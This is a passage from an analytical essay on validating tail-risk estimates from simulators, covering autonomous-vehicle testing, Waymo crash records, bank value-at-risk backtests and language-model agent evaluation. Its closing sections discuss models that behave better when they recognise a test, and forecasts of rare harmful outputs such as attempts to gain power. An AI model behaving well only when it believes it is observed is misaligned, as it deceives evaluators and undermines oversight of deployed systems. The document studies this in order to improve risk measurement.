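The reweighted estimates may be too low. For one of the two driving programs, 1.3 million plain runs gave a 0.133% probability of a time to collision below 0.19 seconds, with a standard error of 0.003 percentage points. The 100,000 reweighted runs gave 0.108%, with a standard error of 0.010 points, so the two differ by 2.5 standard errors. The reweighted estimate is lower in seven of the eight comparisons that O'Kelly and colleagues report. The thresholds overlap, so the comparisons are far from independent, but importance sampling does tend to err in this direction. For example, a sampler that concentrates on sideswipes rarely produces a rear-end crash. Any that occurs carries a very large weight, and the many batches without one underestimate the risk.

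*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gets much larger speed-ups by also changing what the other cars do during the run. Those cars drive normally most of the time, but at selected moments one of them may make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, with a probability set by a trained neural network. The weight of a run is again a product over all its steps, but each normal step contributes a factor of 1, so the product is less noisy than it usually is on long runs.

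Training that network is difficult because hardly any step of a simulated drive contains information about crashes. Feng and colleagues therefore discard the steps at which no crash could happen within, say, the next second, and join up the rest. In one comparison, this removed 99.3% of the steps. The network learned to cause crashes when trained on the remaining steps, but learned nothing when trained on all of them.

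In the basic experiment, a simulated car drives 400 metres and crashes about once in six million runs. Estimating that rate to within 30% with 90% confidence took 190 million plain runs but only 91,000 runs in the adversarial traffic, a speed-up of about 2,100. Crashes were 20,000 times as frequent in the adversarial traffic, but the speed-up was only a tenth of that because the weights vary so much that about 290 weighted crashes are needed to match the precision of 30 ordinary ones. For trips of 25 kilometres, the speed-up fell to about 940.

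Feng and colleagues also drove a real car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving system Autoware, among virtual traffic on two closed tracks. Their estimates reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. They calculate that plain testing would have taken more than 20 million runs on each track, and they base their largest claimed speed-up, a factor of 100,000, on this comparison.

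Feng and colleagues also found that their test environment underestimated the crash rate when the network was trained on data collected with the traffic it was currently learning to produce. They avoided this by collecting the data with a fixed policy. The finding makes the low estimates of O'Kelly and colleagues look less like chance.

### The assumptions about other drivers

Both methods estimate the crash rate in modelled traffic. Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that it has the same expected value as a plain simulation of normal driving. If the traffic model makes dangerous cut-ins ten times too rare, each crash that follows one gets a tenth of its proper weight, and the estimated rate of such crashes is ten times too low. A plain simulation in the same model would make the same error, with 190 million runs instead of 91,000.

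The frequency of dangerous manoeuvres is also the hardest part of a traffic model to learn from recordings. O'Kelly and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks to imitate the drivers in public videos of highway traffic. Earlier work had found that such networks reproduce human lane changes, hard braking and even collision rates quite well. But the videos show only human drivers, and O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that such data contain nothing about how people react to a self-driving car.

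Other hazards are not modeled at all. Feng and colleagues describe driving conditions in six layers but model only two, moving objects and road geometry. The layers they leave for later include weather and temporary changes to the road.

A learned world model, a network that generates what a car's sensors would pick up, could in principle supply some of the missing scenes and help engineers find failures. But estimating tail risk requires knowing how often each scene occurs in reality, and generated scenes don't come with reliable frequencies. A learned model may also predict the dangerous moments badly, as Singh found with a walking robot's falls.

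### Fleet crash records

The largest public record comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, whose cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from the crash reductions it reports.

| Crashes to June 2026 | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
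| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | about 185 | about 1,025 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |

Only the second row matters for the tail, and it depends on three serious crashes. The 95% confidence interval for the expected number of these crashes is 0.6 to 8.8. Even the upper end is far below 58, so chance can't explain the advantage over human drivers. But Waymo's true rate of serious crashes could be anywhere from a fifth of the observed rate to almost three times that rate.

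The human benchmark needs adjusting because companies have to report every contact that causes damage or injury, whereas many human drivers never call the police. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes to the human figure for injuries, but not for serious injuries. It also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive most, but not for the time of day, and it excludes freeways.

*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by IIHS, a research institute of American insurers, supports the general result. The researchers counted only the crashes in federal reports up to 2024 that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, 22% of the total. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and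 in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. The researchers couldn't calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. This is a fair objection to the claim that the software drives better than a careful person in a new car, but it doesn't affect Waymo's crash rate, which a simulator would have to predict.

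Waymo's breakdown by crash type shows that such a prediction would be difficult for rear-end crashes. Up to March 2026, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than the benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% less frequent. There were 73 of these rear-end crashes, almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. They depend partly on how people behave around a robotaxi, and a traffic model trained on human drivers has no examples of that behavior in its training data.

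### The mileage needed for a fatality rate

O'Kelly and colleagues quote a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock, which concluded that self-driving cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and under some scenarios hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. American roads have roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, which is consistent with the study's lower figure.

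Waymo has now driven this distance, but there has been a death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. With one death, the required distance rises to about 430 million miles. The calculation counts deaths regardless of fault, as Waymo's statistics do. The national rate includes freeways and country roads, so it is only a rough standard for city streets.

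Measuring the death rate is much harder than showing that it is below a limit. An evaluator needs to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the rate within 20%. At the human rate, that takes almost nine billion miles, or 44 years at Waymo's pace between April and June 2026, when it added 50 million miles. The software would change many times in that period. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

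### Comparing predicted and observed crashes

None of this shows whether simulated crash rates are accurate. O'Kelly and colleagues tested research software, and Feng and colleagues tested simulated driving models and a car on closed tracks, so there are no public-road crashes to compare with their estimates. Waymo's safety page compares its fleet with human drivers but doesn't give a simulator's predicted crash rate.

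A developer could publish its simulator's forecast of injury crashes before each major software change, then check it against the public crash reports. At its current rate, the fleet has about 34 injury crashes in 50 million miles, or about three months of driving. If the simulator had predicted 17, that would be enough data to reject the forecast. The same distance yields only about half a serious-injury crash, so testing a forecast of those would take many years. An accurate forecast of injury crashes would be some evidence that the simulator also predicts the rarer crashes well, but not proof, because the mix of causes may differ.

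Events in 2026 also show the effect of hazards that a model leaves out. In May, Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites. According to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*, California suspended Waymo's driverless freeway operations in November, after one car drove into a construction zone and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo then recalled the software of 4,488 vehicles. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* counts 11 incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 9, with no collisions.

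A second recall concerned a crash in May. An officer had waved a robotaxi to a stop, passing traffic hid the officer, and the car drove on into another vehicle. A simulator that contains only roads and other cars can't produce this crash, whatever sampling method is used. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also omits the freeway incidents, since it excludes freeways and counts only crashes. We don't know whether Waymo's own simulators included such scenes.

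### Value-at-risk backtests

Banks have the longest record of tail forecasts checked against outcomes. Every day, a bank's model forecasts the VaR of its trading positions, usually at $\alpha$ = 1%, which banks call the 99% level. If the model is right, the next day's loss exceeds the forecast on 1% of days. Bankers call these days exceptions, and they call the comparison of forecasts with losses a backtest.

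Many banks calculate VaR by historical simulation. They apply the price changes of each of the past several hundred days to today's positions, sort the results and read off the loss at the boundary of the worst 1%. This simulator uses the recent past as its transition law, so after a few calm years it contains no crises.

The Basel Committee introduced a test in 1996 in which supervisors count the exceptions over 250 trading days (about one year) and place the model in one of three zones. The last two columns give the probability of each zone if exceptions are independent from day to day.

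| Zone | Exceptions | True rate 1% | True rate 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green | 0–4 | 89% | 44% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 11% | 53% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3% |

A bank whose model is in the green zone faces no penalty. In the yellow zone the bank generally has to hold more capital, and in the red zone supervisors presume that the model is faulty. A model with twice the stated rate of exceptions passes with no penalty 44% of the time. The test is this weak because a correct model averages only 2.5 exceptions a year, and one with twice the stated rate averages only 5. With four years of data and a limit of 14 exceptions, the model with the doubled rate would pass only about 10% of the time, and a correct one would fail about 8% of the time. But a bank's positions and its model can change a lot in four years.

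During the financial crisis, banks' models failed badly enough for even a weak test to detect. UBS, the Swiss bank, had 29 exceptions in 2007 and 50 in 2008, although its model implied two or three a year. In a 2014 study of large American banks, O'Brien and Szerszeń found that VaR forecasts were highly conservative before the crisis, but that exceptions during it were too frequent and came in clusters. A bank could have passed its backtest every year up to 2006 with a model that was about to fail. O'Brien and Szerszeń also tried simple statistical models that raise the forecast as soon as volatility rises. These had fewer exceptions during the crisis and no clusters, so at least part of the failure was avoidable.

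Clusters of exceptions returned in March 2020, when the pandemic hit financial markets. The European Union then allowed supervisors to disregard exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that didn't result from faults in a bank's model. This was reasonable because higher capital requirements in a crisis can force banks to lend less. But it is hard to tell an extraordinary shock from a faulty model when the model's purpose is to forecast extreme losses.

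Counting exceptions also ignores their size. A trader who sells insurance against a market crash earns a small premium on most days and loses far more on, say, one day in 250. The position hardly affects VaR at the 1% level, and the loss counts as a single exception however large it is. Limits on VaR can even encourage such trades, much as the delivery robot's simulator encouraged it to cross the car park.

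The Basel rules now base capital on CVaR at $\alpha$ = 2.5%, but still require backtests of VaR. A CVaR backtest would have to use the size of the tail losses, and only about six days in 250 fall in the worst 2.5%. Banks therefore have decades of evidence on how often losses exceeded VaR, but much less on whether their CVaR forecasts were right.

### Test environments for language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a search engine, a database or a payment service. Developers test agents in environments with simulated versions of these tools. Liu and colleagues sort the differences between these environments and real use into the same four kinds used for robots, and suggest a way to test for each.

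| Gap | Common difference in real use | Suggested test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observation | Typing errors, other languages, faulty speech transcripts | Change the wording or language of a request but not the correct action |
| Action | Many tools with overlapping functions | Add tools with the same name or nearly the same function |
| Transition | Timeouts and incomplete replies | Make calls fail at a chosen rate |
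| Reward | Delays and fees matter as well as correct answers | Offer tools with different costs, some of them hidden |

Their main example of an observation gap is language. When a user writes in Chinese, an agent may choose the right tool but fill in a value in Chinese where the tool accepts only English. GPT-5 made errors in 13.5% of its tool calls with English requests and 28.5% with Chinese ones. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the error rate rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. If errors were independent, the Qwen model would complete a ten-call task without an error 57% of the time in English and 0.2% in Chinese.

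These figures compare one test with another, so they don't measure how far any test is from real use. They also concern frequent errors that usually do little harm, because a tool that receives an invalid value tends to reject it. The transition gap seems more dangerous for the tail. For example, a payment may go through but the confirmation times out, and the agent pays again. This double payment has probability zero in an environment where every call returns at once. Tail-Influence Sampling is efficient with language-model workflows, but it can't reveal this failure because it draws its samples from the same environment.

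### Forecasting rare outputs

Even with a faithful test environment, a developer may test a model on only a few thousand requests before millions of people use it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) try to forecast the worst behaviour at deployment scale from such a small sample.

Their method starts from the elicitation probability $p$ of each request, the probability that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. For a specific reply, an evaluator can calculate $p$ by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to its successive words. That gives a value even for replies that would appear once in a hundred million attempts, so the evaluator doesn't have to wait for one. The method then converts each probability into a score,

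$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

and looks at the requests with the highest scores. Among these, the logarithm of the fraction of requests that score above $\psi$ falls roughly in a straight line as $\psi$ increases. The evaluator extends the line to the number of requests expected in use, which is a form of extreme value extrapolation.

Suppose the highest elicitation probability is typically $10^{-8}$ among 100 requests and $10^{-6}$ among 1,000. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase in requests multiplies the exponent by three quarters, so the highest probability is about 0.003% among 10,000 requests, 0.04% among 100,000 and 0.3% among a million. An evaluator who read one reply to each of the 1,000 test requests would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

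Jones and colleagues report successful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many requests as they tested. The behaviours they forecast included help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power. An earlier method by Wu and Hilton (2024) covered only single-word outputs on artificial requests. However, the forecasts by Jones and colleagues are sensitive to the few highest scores. If the second figure in the example were $3\times10^{-6}$ instead of $10^{-6}$, the forecast for a million requests would be 1.5% instead of 0.3%.

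The method also assumes test requests come from the same distribution as real ones. If some users write in a way that no test request resembles, the line contains no information about them. For an agent that acts over many steps, the test would also have to reproduce the situations the agent gets into, and that reproduction would have all the gaps described above.

### Models that recognise a test

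Unlike a walking robot, a language model can pick up signs that it is being tested, such as an implausible company name or a suspiciously simple file system, and may behave differently because of them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would have ranked the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges. Both did better on agent tasks than on chats. These results are for 2025 models, and recognising a test when asked doesn't prove that a model acts on the knowledge.

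If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, the estimated risk can be much too low. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 1% of real tasks, but recognises four tests in five and behaves well in those, so its rate in testing is 0.2%. These are the delivery robot's real and simulated crash rates, so if harmful runs are worth 0 and all others 100, the CVaR at 5% is again 80 in use and 96 in testing. To correct the estimate with importance weights, the evaluator would have to know how often the agent recognised the tests.

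The test could also overestimate the risk, since a model that treats a situation as an exercise may do things it wouldn't do if it treated the consequences as real. So the evaluator can't simply add a safety margin in one direction.

Building tests from records of real tasks removes many of the signs that the agent is being tested. But a record contains only the replies to actions that somebody took. Once the agent does something else, the evaluator has to invent what happens next, and the invented part may reveal that it is a test.

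### From test results to risk in use

An evaluator can observe harmful actions more often by starting the agent in a situation that makes them more likely. As with the delivery robot's trials in the busy street, the evaluator must then know how often such situations arise in real tasks to convert the observed rate into a risk per task. The evaluator also needs to know how often the developer's safeguards would stop the action.

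Researchers could check such a forecast against deployment records, but only for models that developers release. A model held back because it did badly in tests will have no deployment record to compare with those tests. The public record will therefore mostly cover models whose estimated risk was low enough for release.
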